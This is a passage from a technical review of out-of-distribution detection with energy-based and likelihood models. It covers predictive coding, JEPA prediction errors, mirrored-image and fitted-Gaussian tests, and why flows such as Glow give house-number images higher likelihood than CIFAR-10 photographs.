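As a check, Tonin and colleagues treated new Fashion-MNIST images as unfamiliar and compared their scores with those of the training images. A score that depends only on which dataset an image comes from should have an AUROC of 0.5. The full energy had an AUROC of 0.541 and the projection error 0.527, but the variational autoencoder's reconstruction error had 0.658, so it evidently depends quite strongly on whether an image was in the training set.

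The ranking reversed on heartbeat recordings. The model was trained on normal heartbeats, and four kinds of abnormal heartbeat were the unfamiliar inputs. The full energy had an AUROC of 0.940 and an FPR95 of 6.2%, almost the same as a variational autoencoder, while the projection error was at chance, with an AUROC of 0.504.

The model's size may explain this failure. The heartbeat encoder's layers have ten units, and the hidden variable also has ten dimensions. If the features are the ten outputs of the last layer, the chosen directions fill the whole feature space, and the projection error is zero for every heartbeat, as in the k = 2 column of the PCA example. In that case, the failure would not be evidence of how a narrower projection performs on heartbeats.

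Of the four families, this one gives the most direct evidence about minimum energy, because training lowers the average of the full energy itself and used no class labels except to select normal heartbeats. But the evidence is narrow, since all the image results come from models trained on one clothing collection.

### Errors that remain after inference

Predictive coding began as a model of the brain in which each layer of a network predicts the activity of the next. Its energy is the sum of the squared prediction errors. Pinchetti, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks*, write it, up to a constant, as

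F(h) = ½ Σ ‖hₗ − fₗ(hₗ₋₁)‖²,

where hₗ is the activity of layer l and fₗ is the prediction from the layer before. The input stays fixed while gradient descent changes the hidden activities to lower F. This search is called inference, and the prediction error that remains is the network's estimate of the minimum energy. The weights then take a step that lowers the remaining energy on the training data.

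In a generative network, predictions run from the hidden layers to the image. All the errors have a fixed variance, so the joint density of image and hidden activities has a constant partition function. Even so, minimising over the hidden activities can lead to collapse. Take one hidden number z and the energy ½z² + ½(x − wz)². Minimising over z gives

M(x) = x² / (2(1 + w²)),

which approaches zero for every x as w grows. The exact negative log density of x has the further term ½ log(1 + w²), which would stop this growth. For images, a hidden layer with fewer units than the image has pixels makes a flat surface harder to reach, with the same caveat as for other nonlinear bottlenecks.

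In a discriminative network, predictions run from the image to the label. If the label is not fixed, an ordinary forward pass sets every layer equal to its prediction, so the energy that depends on the hidden activities and the label is zero for every image. A useful score must therefore fix the label to some class.

Suppose that a network has one hidden unit, that the forward pass leaves an output error r, and that the output changes by v for each unit of change in the hidden activity. Before inference, the energy is r²/2. Inference shifts the hidden activity to share the error between the two layers, which lowers the energy to r²/(2(1 + v²)). In a linear network, v is the same for every input, so inference does not change the ranking of inputs by energy. In a nonlinear network, v depends on the input, and an input keeps more of its energy if the output hardly responds to the hidden activity.

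Pinchetti and colleagues trained a discriminative network with three hidden layers of 512 units to classify MNIST digits. They computed energies before inference and after 100 inference steps, both for digits and for four unfamiliar datasets: printed letters (notMNIST), Japanese characters (KMNIST), handwritten Latin letters (EMNIST letters) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

All four collections of unfamiliar images had clearly higher energies than the digits, both before and after inference, and most of the images had energies outside the digits' range. Before inference, the energy was strongly correlated with the softmax score, the classifier's highest class probability. This is expected if the label is held at the predicted class, because the only error at that stage is in the output. After inference, the relationship became nonlinear, especially where the classifier was unsure.

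The energy also separated digits from unfamiliar images better than the softmax score did. The difference was larger when Pinchetti and colleagues kept only the lowest quarter of the scores, which they regard as the hardest cases. That comparison is harder to interpret because the lowest quarters by energy and by softmax score may contain different images. *K-Way Energy Probes for Metacognition Reduce to Softmax* (2026) also argues that label energies in such networks carry much the same information as the softmax score.

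This network is a poor example of a model trained only to lower the average energy of its data. It learned from labels, and its output layer was trained with a cross-entropy loss, which raises the energy of the wrong labels as it lowers the energy of the right one.

In *Bidirectional predictive coding*, Oliviers, Tang and Bogacz (2025) use only squared errors, so their loss has no contrastive step. However, the networks in their energy comparison also learned from labels. Their network predicts in both directions from one set of hidden activities, and its energy is a weighted sum of the generative and discriminative errors. They compared it with a generative network and a discriminative network that were trained separately.

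The first comparison used four points in the plane, (±1, ±1), where the label depends on whether the two coordinates have the same sign. The discriminative network had low energy over broad regions far from the four points. The generative network had its lowest energy at the mean of each class, which for both classes is (0, 0), where there are no training points. Adding the two networks' energies kept both faults. The bidirectional network had narrow low-energy regions around the data points.

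Sharing the hidden activities helps to explain the difference. Write A(h) for the generative error and B(h) for the discriminative error of one input. For any fixed weights,

min over h of [A(h) + B(h)] ≥ min over h of A(h) + min over h of B(h).

Separate networks can each have their own activities, whereas the bidirectional network needs one set that fits both directions, so its energy is higher for inputs on which the two directions disagree. Training reduces this disagreement on familiar inputs, but more of it may well remain on unfamiliar ones.

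For MNIST, Oliviers and colleagues fixed the label to a digit, started from a random image and changed the image until its energy was within the lowest 10% of energies for real test digits. The separate networks together gave energies this low to images with noisy backgrounds and poorly formed digits. Images from the bidirectional network were much more realistic. Their Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far generated images are from real ones, was 44.4, compared with 140.5 for the separate networks.

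The search found some images that are plainly not digits but to which the separate networks give low energy. It did not measure how often the bidirectional network would flag images from another collection, so it is stronger evidence for the explanation of the energy surface than for any claim about detection accuracy.

### Errors in predicting features

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts the features of one part of the data from another part, such as the next few seconds of a recording from the last few. If f is the encoder and g the predictor, the energy of a context x and a target y is

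E(x, y) = ‖g(f(x)) − f(y)‖².

In anomaly detection, both x and y have already been recorded, so the score is the energy of the observed pair rather than the minimum energy over y. That minimum would usually be close to zero for any x, as with the ordinary predictors in the previous section.

Lowering this energy alone would allow the encoder to collapse. While building an automation system for engineering and operations, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026, *GURU*) compared two ways to prevent this: the slowly updated average of the encoder described in the previous section, and SIGReg, a penalty that pushes the features in a batch toward a normal distribution along many random directions. They saw collapse with the averaged encoder, while training with SIGReg was generally stable. However, their best model for predicting close approaches between satellites used the averaged encoder.

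Grosvenor and colleagues also tried the approach on a small nuclear reactor design. The encoder learned from recordings of normal operation, without labelled faults. They then added artificial disturbances to the temperature sensors, the heat removal and the power, and compared four scores from the same encoder: the latent prediction error, the largest such error over several crops, the drift of the features, and the distance to the nearest features of normal recordings.

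The nearest-neighbour score gave the best balance between catching disturbances and accepting normal operation, and was the most consistent across fault types. Grosvenor and colleagues call the experiment a sanity check and conclude that performance depends on the scoring rule, the reference recordings and the threshold as well as on the encoder.

With a single neighbour, this score is itself a minimum energy:

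M(x) = min over i of ‖f(x) − f(xᵢ)‖²,

where the hidden variable i picks one of the stored normal recordings. But average-energy training could not have learned it, because every stored recording is its own nearest neighbour and has energy zero under any encoder. The reactor result therefore supports distance from familiar features as a score more than it supports the prediction energy that training lowered.

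This may be because a fault can be predictable. If a sensor reads 20 degrees too high and stays there, the next few seconds are easy to predict from the last few, so the prediction error may soon fall again, even though the features can still be far from those of any normal recording. Nearest-neighbour scores can wrongly flag rare but normal behaviour, because it also lies far from most stored examples. *LEAP* (2026), a detector for time series, therefore corrects the distance for the local density of normal examples and combines it with a prediction error.

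*World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) compared failure scores for robot inspection and found latent prediction error the most accurate. Its detections came 1.8 to 3.5 seconds earlier, on average, than a human observer's. The paper's model also produced a reconstruction error and a measure of spread, so its training probably involved more than predicting features.

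In driving data, the benefit of training was small. *Zero-Label Driving Scenario Complexity Detection via Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2026) ranked 1,322 traffic scenarios by a JEPA surprise score. The aim was to put the 577 complex scenarios, such as those with unprotected turns or nearby pedestrians, first. Average precision was 0.512 for the trained model and 0.489 for an encoder with random weights, compared with about 0.436 for a random ranking. The random encoder did better in the top 5% of the ranking, where 65.2% of its scenarios were complex, compared with 56.1% for the trained model. Complex scenarios are not necessarily out-of-distribution, so this is only indirect evidence about detecting unfamiliar inputs.

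A low prediction error does not prove that the predictor has learned much. In *Prediction or Persistence?*, Maheshwari (2026) tested how often video models gave the true continuation of a clip the lowest energy among eleven candidates. A control replaced each model's prediction with the features of the clip just seen. V-JEPA 2.1 was correct 73.6% of the time, compared with 44.4% for its control. The largest V-JEPA 2 model tested reached 43.7%, against 39.6% for its control. For one-second continuations, a smaller V-JEPA 2 model did worse than its control. The same control would be useful for testing anomaly detectors, because a sudden change in a recording can raise the energy even if the predictor only copies the recent past.

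## What do other datasets, mirrored images and fitted Gaussians each test?

Most of the detection results so far came from testing a model on another dataset. This is the easiest test to run, but the new images differ from the training images in many ways, so it's hard to know which difference raised the energy. Two other tests change less. One mirrors the familiar images, and the other samples inputs from a fitted Gaussian, which has the same mean and covariance as the training data.

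| Test inputs | Same as in the training data | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Another dataset | Nothing by design | Content, contrast and texture together |
| Mirrored images | Every pixel value | Where the pixels are |
| Fitted Gaussian | Mean and covariance | All other structure |

### Another dataset

Suppose a model trained on pictures of clothing gives high energy to handwritten digits. Digits are thin strokes on a mostly black background, so a detector that only measured the share of black pixels might also do well. The model could therefore have a high AUROC even if it has learned very little about clothing.

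A low AUROC is also hard to interpret. If the partition function Z exists, the energy defines a density p_θ, and its average over data from a distribution q is

mean of E over q = KL(q ‖ p_θ) + H(q) − log Z.

Here H(q) is the entropy of q, which is larger for more varied data, and KL(q ‖ p_θ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if q and p_θ are equal and positive otherwise. *Resultant* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same decomposition for likelihoods and argues that clothing pictures should have higher entropy than digits because they vary more. So in principle, a simple unfamiliar dataset can have lower average energy than a varied training set even if the model fits the training set perfectly.

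The result can depend heavily on which dataset the model was trained on. In *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020), Morningstar, Ham and colleagues trained Glow, a normalising flow, by maximum likelihood. When trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, it had an AUROC of only 0.064 on SVHN house numbers, but when trained on SVHN, it had an AUROC of 0.990 on CIFAR-10. The first result can also occur without likelihood training. In *Learning Energy-Based Models in High-Dimensional Spaces with Multi-scale Denoising Score Matching* (2019), a network trained to remove noise from CIFAR-10 images gave house numbers lower energy than its training images.

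Mirroring and fitted Gaussians avoid the entropy problem. Mirroring only rearranges pixels, so H(q) stays the same. A normal distribution has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given covariance, so H(q) is at least as high for the fitted Gaussian as for the data. If the model fits its data perfectly, neither the mirrored images nor the Gaussian samples can have a lower average energy than the data.

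### Two reasons for a score of 0.5 on mirrored images

An energy M may be unchanged by reflection, so that M(Tx) = M(x) for every image x and its mirror image Tx. The AUROC against mirrored copies of the same images is then exactly 0.5. For example, if two images have energies 1 and 3, their mirrored copies also have energies 1 and 3. Of the four pairs of a copy and an original, one is in the right order, one is in the wrong order, and two are ties, so the AUROC is (1 + 0 + ½ + ½)/4 = 0.5. The same cancellation happens for every two images in a larger set.

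The data themselves may also be mirror-symmetric. *Visual Chirality* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2020) defines this as D(x) = D(Tx), where D is the distribution of the images and T mirrors an image. The individual images need not be symmetric. For example, a collection with equally many left and right hands is symmetric even though each hand differs from its reflection. Mirroring such a collection gives more images from the same distribution, so no score can do better than 0.5 except by luck in a finite sample.

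The PCA example from earlier shows how to tell the two cases apart. If the two coordinates are the pixels of a tiny image, mirroring exchanges their variances. With k = 0, mirroring leaves every input's energy unchanged, so the AUROC is 0.5. With k = 1, the AUROC is 0.84 for normally distributed data. The data are the same for both values of k, so the failure at k = 0 must come from the energy.

If a classifier trained to tell real images from their mirrored copies succeeds on new images, the data aren't symmetric. Lin and colleagues trained one on 700,000 Instagram photographs of people and reached 92% accuracy on images shrunk to a fixed size. The classifier relied partly on traces of JPEG compression near the edges of the images. Random cropping made these traces less useful, and accuracy fell to 80%. Removing photographs with text lowered it to 74%. The remaining cues included shirt collars,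 watches and the way people hold phones. The models reached only 55% to 59% on general photographs from Flickr. A classifier trained on faces reached 81% on new faces from the same collection but 60% on faces from another.

Photographs can thus be asymmetric in ways that people hardly notice, and some of the asymmetry is unrelated to content. Lin and colleagues also show that JPEG compression and demosaicing, the step in which a camera fills in missing colours, together leave an asymmetric trace that survives random cropping. A score that detects mirrored photographs might be responding to such a trace. Their classifiers saw mirrored images during training, which gave them an advantage over an energy model.

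Vertical flips should usually be easier to detect than the horizontal flips discussed so far, since the sky is above the ground and trousers have the waistband at the top.

### The information-bottleneck rate

Alemi, Fischer and Dillon (2018), in *Uncertainty in the Variational Information Bottleneck*, tested a score on mirrored clothing, digits and noise. They trained a classifier on Fashion-MNIST in which every image has to pass through a small random code. An encoder turns the image x into a distribution e(z|x) over a code z of three numbers, and a decoder predicts the label y from z. The model also learns one distribution m(z) of codes that is shared by all images. The score is the rate,

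R(x) = KL(e(z|x) ‖ m(z)),

which is low when an image's codes fall where codes are common. Training minimises the average of

−log q(y|z) + βR(x),

where q(y|z) is the probability that the decoder gives to the correct label and β sets the weight of the rate.

Training therefore only pushes the average rate down, and only on the training data. This alone would cause collapse, because an encoder that outputs m(z) for every image has a rate of zero everywhere. But this code contains no information about the image, so the label loss would be high.

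The rate is the length of the code that the encoder picks, so it is still not a minimum energy. Minimising it separately for each image over all possible encodings would always give zero. The shared distribution m(z) is also normalised, but only over three numbers rather than whole images.

The table compares the rate with the entropy of an ordinary classifier's class probabilities, with and without a temperature of 100, which flattens the probabilities. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the FPR95.

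| Test images | Rate | Ordinary classifier | Ordinary classifier, temperature 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 0.976, 9.6% | 0.873, 79.5% | 0.992, 0.6% |
| MNIST digits | 0.927, 27.3% | 0.732, 78.4% | 0.889, 41.9% |
| Clothing flipped horizontally | 0.687, 73.0% | 0.660, 86.7% | 0.678, 77.1% |
| Clothing flipped vertically | 0.897, 34.4% | 0.856, 64.5% | 0.921, 38.5% |

The rate detects upside-down clothing almost as well as it detects digits. Since an upside-down shirt has the same pixel values as an upright one, the rate must depend on how the pixels are arranged.

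The result for horizontal flips seems to be weaker mostly because most clothes look much the same in a mirror. Shoes are the exception, since nearly all of them point left in Fashion-MNIST. Alemi and colleagues found that mirroring clearly raised the rates of sandals, sneakers and ankle boots, while for most other classes the rates overlapped heavily with the originals. These three classes make up 30% of the images. If all classes had similar rates to begin with, and mirroring raised every shoe above every unmirrored image but changed nothing else, the AUROC would be 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65, close to the measured 0.687.

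It is less clear that the rate is the cause. At temperature 100, the ordinary classifier had a higher AUROC on noise and vertical flips, and nearly the same AUROC on horizontal flips. Learning the labels may be enough to make a network sensitive to orientation.

Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, repeated the test without the learned numbers that the first version added to each pixel position to give the network information about location in the image. The AUROC hardly changed for clothing images flipped horizontally (0.667) or vertically (0.902), but it fell from 0.976 to 0.796 for uniform noise. The good results on clothing evidently don't carry over to the photographs in CIFAR-10, where the AUROC was close to chance even for noise (0.540 for uniform and 0.458 for Gaussian).

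Choi and colleagues also measured the rate of a variational autoencoder, which learns without labels. Its training maximises a lower bound on the likelihood, and the need to reconstruct the image prevents the rate from collapsing. Trained on clothing, it had an AUROC of at least 0.990 on both kinds of noise but only 0.586 on vertical flips. They conclude that codes learned by generating images are more useful for OOD detection than codes learned by classifying them, but in their own results the classifier's rate detected flips better, on both digits and clothing and in both directions. A classifier may need to know which end is the top to tell trousers from a dress. Alemi and colleagues noticed that their classifier tended to label upside-down trousers as dresses and upside-down dresses as trousers.

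### Flipped digits and flipped photographs

Choi and colleagues' main proposal in 2018 was WAIC, which corrects likelihood by averaging the log-likelihoods of five models and subtracting their variance. Its AUROC was 1.000 on both kinds of noise for every training set, and on house numbers for models trained on CIFAR-10. Two years later, Morningstar and colleagues repeated the house-number test with five models of their own and got 0.143, so the 2018 result for that pair is not reliable.

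The table lists both papers' flip tests alongside later ones. Each cell gives the AUROC for horizontal flips, then for vertical flips.

| Score | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-bottleneck rate, 2018 | 0.637, 0.751 | 0.667, 0.902 | 0.506, 0.512 |
| Variational autoencoder's rate, 2018 | 0.600, 0.618 | 0.534, 0.586 | not reported |
| WAIC, 2018 | 0.850, 0.813 | 0.624, 0.740 | 0.500, 0.504 |
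| WAIC, 2020 | 0.861, 0.821 | 0.503, 0.473 | 0.499, 0.505 |
| Likelihood, 2020 | 0.839, 0.838 | 0.658, 0.702 | 0.501, 0.505 |
| Density of states, 2020 | 0.760, 0.818 | 0.658, 0.748 | 0.507, 0.533 |
| Diffusion model, 2023 | not reported | 0.65, 0.89 | 0.51, 0.63 |
| Two autoencoders, 2024 | 0.77, 0.78 | 0.67, 0.87 | 0.53, 0.65 |

The density-of-states score, from Morningstar and colleagues, flags an image when several statistics of a trained model take an unusual combination of values. The last two rows come from *Rethinking Test-time Likelihood* (Huang, He and Lui, 2024), whose own method combines the reconstruction error of one autoencoder with the codes of another. All the models in the table except the information bottleneck learned without labels, mostly by maximising a likelihood or a bound on it. The table has no results for minimum energy as a score in models trained only to lower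 average energy on their data.

Most of the scores detect mirrored digits fairly well, but hardly any detect mirrored photographs. A simple energy helps to explain the difference. Let E(x) = ‖x − μ‖², where μ is the average training image. Mirroring changes the average of the data to Tμ and leaves the total variance alone, so the average energy of mirrored images is

tr(Σ) + ‖Tμ − μ‖²,

where Σ is the covariance of the training images. The increase is the squared distance between the average image and its own reflection. Digits are centred and mostly written the same way round, so their average image is clearly lopsided. Cars and horses can face either way, so the average photograph is probably close to symmetric. Deep models can use much more than the average image, but they have less to go on when it gives nothing away.

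Flipped photographs can sometimes be detected. Choi and colleagues report that ODIN, the improved classifier score of Liang and colleagues, had an AUROC of 0.842 on vertically flipped CIFAR-10 images. The data must therefore be asymmetric from top to bottom, though the likelihood and WAIC did not detect this. On horizontally flipped images, ODIN's AUROC was 0.501, which could mean that the photographs are nearly symmetric from left to right or that its classifier had trained with mirrored copies.

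The house numbers in SVHN are an even clearer case, because a mirrored 2 or 7 is not a digit and so the dataset can't be symmetric. Glow trained on SVHN still had AUROCs of only 0.504 and 0.502 for the two flips. Flipping raises the score of an MNIST digit but is barely detectable when the digit is part of a photograph, probably because colours, shading and texture account for most of the likelihood there. The diffusion model did somewhat better, with 0.62 and 0.58. Huang and colleagues think near-chance results are to be expected, because a mirrored photograph differs from a familiar one in only one underlying factor.

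### Fitted Gaussians and quadratic energies

A fitted Gaussian tests whether the energy depends on anything beyond the mean and covariance. Many simple energies are quadratic, meaning that they can be written as

E(x) = xᵀAx + bᵀx + c

for some matrix A, vector b and number c. If the data have mean μ and covariance Σ, the average of xxᵀ is Σ + μμᵀ, so

mean of E = tr(AΣ) + μᵀAμ + bᵀμ + c.

The right-hand side depends only on μ and Σ, which are the same for the data and the fitted Gaussian, so every quadratic energy has the same average on both. The earlier result for PCA is a special case, so a hidden variable does not necessarily help.

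*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) gives a more general version for smooth losses. It expands the loss around the mean input, which makes the expected loss a sum of the data's moments, each multiplied by a derivative of the loss. For a quadratic energy, all derivatives beyond the second are zero, so the sum stops at the covariance.

Equal averages do not imply an AUROC of 0.5, because the energies can be spread differently around the average. Suppose the data are single numbers in two clusters of equal size, centred at −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The fitted Gaussian then has the same mean as the data, 0, and the same variance, 1 + 0.01 = 1.01.

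Training k-means with one prototype puts the prototype at 0, where the average energy is lowest. The energy of a point x is then x², which averages 1.01 for both the data and the Gaussian. But nearly all the data have energies close to 1, while about two thirds of the Gaussian samples have energies below 1 and a few have much higher ones. The AUROC is about 0.32, which means that Gaussian samples usually have lower energy than the data and so score as more in-distribution. Data with long tails can produce the opposite result.

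Now train it with two prototypes, which end up at −1 and +1. The minimum energy is the squared distance to the nearest one,

M(x) = min((x − 1)², (x + 1)²) = (|x| − 1)².

On the data its average is 0.01, the variance within a cluster. On the Gaussian it is

mean of x² − 2 × mean of |x| + 1 = 1.01 − 2√(2 × 1.01/π) + 1 ≈ 0.41.

For the model with two prototypes, the average energy on the Gaussian is 41 times as high as on the data, and the AUROC is about 0.92. Much of the Gaussian lies in the gap between the clusters, where this model has high energy. Both models were trained only to lower the average energy of the data, but the second detects the Gaussian because its energy is a minimum over two prototypes, which is not a quadratic function of x.

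Reflecting these data around 0 only swaps the two clusters, so the AUROC on a mirror test is 0.5 for any score, and neither model would pass.

Ordinary noise is a much weaker test than a fitted Gaussian. Under PCA with k directions, noise centred on the average training image, with uncorrelated pixels of variance s², has an average energy of s²(D − k), where D is the number of pixels. Real images have little variance in the directions that PCA leaves out, because neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated. Even a quadratic energy should therefore flag noise easily. Choi and colleagues test "Gaussian" images but do not say that the noise matches the mean and covariance of the training images, so their test does not replace one with a fitted Gaussian.

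MNIST pixels are mostly black or white, but samples from a Gaussian fitted to them contain many shades of grey and even negative values. An energy based only on how often each brightness occurs could therefore flag every sample without measuring shape. That energy would be the same for mirrored digits and the originals, because mirroring leaves the brightness values unchanged. Clipping the Gaussian samples to the allowed range would not solve the problem, because it changes their mean and covariance.

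### A fitted Gaussian during training

In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026) used fitted Gaussians to track what a network learns. They trained a network to predict the noise added to greyscale CIFAR-10 images. During training, they measured its average error on new real images, on samples from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance, and on samples from a Gaussian that matched only the mean.

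At first, the error was the same on the real images and both Gaussians. It then stopped improving on the Gaussian that matched only the mean, but for about the first 1,000 training steps it stayed equal on the real images and the Gaussian that also matched the covariance. After that, the error was lower on the real images because the network had begun to use structure that that Gaussian lacks. Bardone and colleagues found the same order on CelebA, a dataset of face photographs.

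The equal errors are expected if the network still acts as a linear filter, because its squared error is then quadratic in the image. Bardone and colleagues also prove for a simplified model that the order can reflect how much data each kind of structure requires. With d input dimensions, the number of samples needed grows roughly in proportion to d for the covariance, but at least as fast as d³ for fourth-order structure. If the two kinds of structure are related, the number needed for fourth-order structure also grows only roughly in proportion to d. An undertrained energy model might likewise depend on little more than the covariance.

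This is only indirect evidence about minimum energy. The measured quantity was an average denoising error rather than a score for each image, so it gives no AUROC. Denoising also counts as a contrastive method in LeCun's division.

### All three tests on one model

No published study appears to have run all three tests on one model trained only to lower average energy. The predictive coding network of Pinchetti and colleagues is one of the closest cases, but it was trained with labels, and they compared its energies only across datasets. The information-bottleneck rate has been tested on other datasets and on flipped images, but not on a fitted Gaussian.

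The missing experiment would take little compute. For example, Tonin and colleagues trained their Stiefel-restricted kernel machine on Fashion-MNIST without labels and have already tested it on four other datasets. Scoring flipped clothing and samples from a fitted Gaussian would require no further training. Turning the clothing upside down would be more informative than mirroring it, since most of the classes are nearly symmetric from left to right. PCA on the raw pixels could be the baseline, because its average energy on the fitted Gaussian must equal its average on the training data.

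## Does the score do better than a normalised likelihood?

The score sometimes does better than a normalised likelihood. Normalisation matters because it changes what the model learns during training, not because the score leaves out Z at test time. Likelihood models fail on some of the same unfamiliar inputs as energy models, and most of the explanations for these failures apply to both.

### House numbers in a model of animals and vehicles

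In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained the normalising flow Glow on CIFAR-10 photographs. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower number means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension, and SVHN images of house numbers averaged 2.389. Over the 3,072 values in each image, the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits, so the density of an average house-number image is roughly 10^994 times that of an average photograph.

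A flow trained on clothing likewise assigned a higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing, at 1.833 bits against 2.958, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Variational autoencoders and PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, had the same problem. Averaging the likelihoods of five flows made almost no difference, and the gap was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have avoided it.

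Du and Mordatch (2019), in *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models*, report AUROCs for CIFAR-10 against SVHN of 0.24 for Glow and 0.32 for PixelCNN++. Choi and colleagues got 0.075 with their own Glow. For images of a single colour, Du and Mordatch found an AUROC of 0.0 with both models, which means the models gave practically every single-colour image a higher likelihood than every CIFAR-10 photograph.

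### Dropping Z after training

Any normalised model is also an energy model. Setting E(x) = −log p(x) gives Glow an energy with Z = 1, and its AUROC on house numbers is still 0.24. For any other value of Z, log Z cancels when we compare two inputs, as the first section showed, so computing Z doesn't change how the score ranks them.

This holds for one fixed model and a score that depends only on its energy. It can fail for scores that combine several models or use gradients with respect to the weights, as some of the methods below do.

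### Simple images

The most direct explanation is that simple images get high likelihoods whatever the training data. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, attribute the failures to input complexity having too much influence on the likelihood. One of their experiments, described in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), starts from random noise and repeatedly averages neighbouring pixels. The likelihood rises as the images become simpler.

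Nalisnick and colleagues derived a similar effect for a version of Glow that stretches volume by the same factor everywhere. They approximated its log-likelihood by a quadratic function around the mean image and assumed that both datasets have the same mean. Which dataset gets the higher likelihood then depends only on the pixel variances. Summed over pixel positions, the variances in the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. SVHN has the smaller variance in every channel, so the approximation predicts a higher likelihood for it whatever weights the model learns. They also made images greyer, which reduces the variance, and the likelihoods rose as predicted.

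Unnormalised energies have the same weakness, as the PCA example with the reduced narrow variance and Tonin and colleagues' results on simple shapes showed. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, have it too. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) finds that complexity strongly affects the parts of these models' likelihood bound that come from low noise levels.

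### Typical samples and most probable points

In high dimensions, samples from a distribution may almost never fall near its point of highest density. For example, in a standard normal distribution with 3,072 dimensions and the energy E(x) = ‖x‖²/2, the centre has the highest density and an energy of 0. Samples have an average energy of 1,536 with a standard deviation of about 39, so the centre's energy is about 39 standard deviations below average. Samples almost never fall near the centre, despite its high density, because the region around it has so little volume. Nearly all samples fall in a region called the typical set.

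*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa et al., 2019) suggests that images of house numbers, like the centre of this distribution, have high density but lie outside the typical set. This would explain why a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything that looks like a house number.

The evidence from trained flows is mixed. Glow is supposed to map its training images to a standard normal distribution, whose samples lie about √3072 ≈ 55.4 from the centre. Choi and colleagues found that it mapped CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA to average distances between 42 and 54. Using the gap from 55.4 as a score gave an AUROC of 0.744 on SVHN but only 0.229 on CelebA.

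### Errors outside the data

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the failures to errors in the models instead. They argue that nobody would expect to draw a house number from the true CIFAR-10 distribution, even with infinitely many samples. If so, house numbers have zero density under that distribution, a perfect model would detect them with an AUROC of 1, and any high likelihood a model gives them is an error.

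Such an error can barely change the training loss. Suppose the true distribution is uniform over a million images, and there are 10,000 unfamiliar ones. A model that moves 1% of its probability to the unfamiliar images gives each of them a probability of 10⁻⁶, and each familiar image 0.99 × 10⁻⁶. The unfamiliar images are now more likely, but the average negative log-likelihood on familiar data rises by only about 0.01, from 13.82 to 13.83. The model still generates familiar images 99% of the time.

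Zhang and colleagues add that the typical set is an arbitrary boundary. In long sequences where each entry is 1 with probability 75%, the all-ones sequence is the most probable, but it is not typical, because typical sequences have about 75% ones. Replacing one typical sequence with the all-ones sequence gives a set of the same size with a slightly higher total probability. Small size and high probability therefore don't explain why the typical set should be used rather than another set.

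Their case assumes that the true distributions don't overlap, which they acknowledge can't be tested. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, reply that even the slightest Gaussian noise on the images makes both densities positive everywhere. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) also defends typicality. It argues, because its own test succeeds, that a likelihood test can fail without the model being bad.

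For house numbers, model error seems the more plausible cause. It fits well with the effect of simplicity, since the models are wrong outside their data and tend to err in favour of simple images. The argument applies even more strongly to average-energy training. In the example with a million images, favouring the unfamiliar ones raises a likelihood model's loss by 0.01, but it would not raise the average-energy loss at all.

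### Corrections to the likelihood

The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) flags inputs whose likelihood is unusually high or unusually low. It scores a batch of M test inputs by the distance between the batch's average −log p and the average over the training data. The threshold is the 99th percentile of the scores of 50 batches of the same size, drawn from held-out familiar data.

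With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and all batches of ten, with about 1% false alarms. Larger batches help because averaging reduces the spread of the scores. But even large batches may not help when the likelihoods of the two datasets have nearly the same distribution. With a PixelCNN trained on clothing, the test flagged only 1% of batches of 25 printed letters, about the same as for batches of two.

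For an energy model, log Z cancels from this score too, leaving |E(x) − mean training energy| for a single input. A two-sided test might therefore flag simple images whose minimum energy is too low, but only if the energies of familiar inputs cluster away from zero. In the PCA example with one left-out direction, the most common training energies are close to zero, so no energy is suspiciously low. With hundreds of left-out directions, the energies would cluster around their average, and a very low one could stand out.

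Likelihood ratios instead compare the model with a second one. In the version by Ren and colleagues, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, the second model has the same form but trains on perturbed copies of the data. The perturbations are meant to destroy the content of an image while keeping its background statistics. The score is

log p_b(x) − log p(x),

where p_b is the second model's density. If simplicity raises both likelihoods equally, it cancels. The result depends on the perturbations: Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, found that methods which train on perturbed inputs fail for some unfamiliar datasets.

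Serrà and colleagues replace the second model with an ordinary image compressor. Their score is the model's bits per dimension minus the compressor's. If a compressor needed 5.5 bits per dimension for an average photograph and 3.0 for an average house number, Glow's figures would give scores of 3.464 − 5.5 ≈ −2.04 and 2.389 − 3.0 ≈ −0.61. The house number would correctly have the higher score. Serrà and colleagues report results comparable to or better than existing methods on a wide range of datasets and models. The 2023 diffusion paper proposes a similar correction and also reports competitive results.

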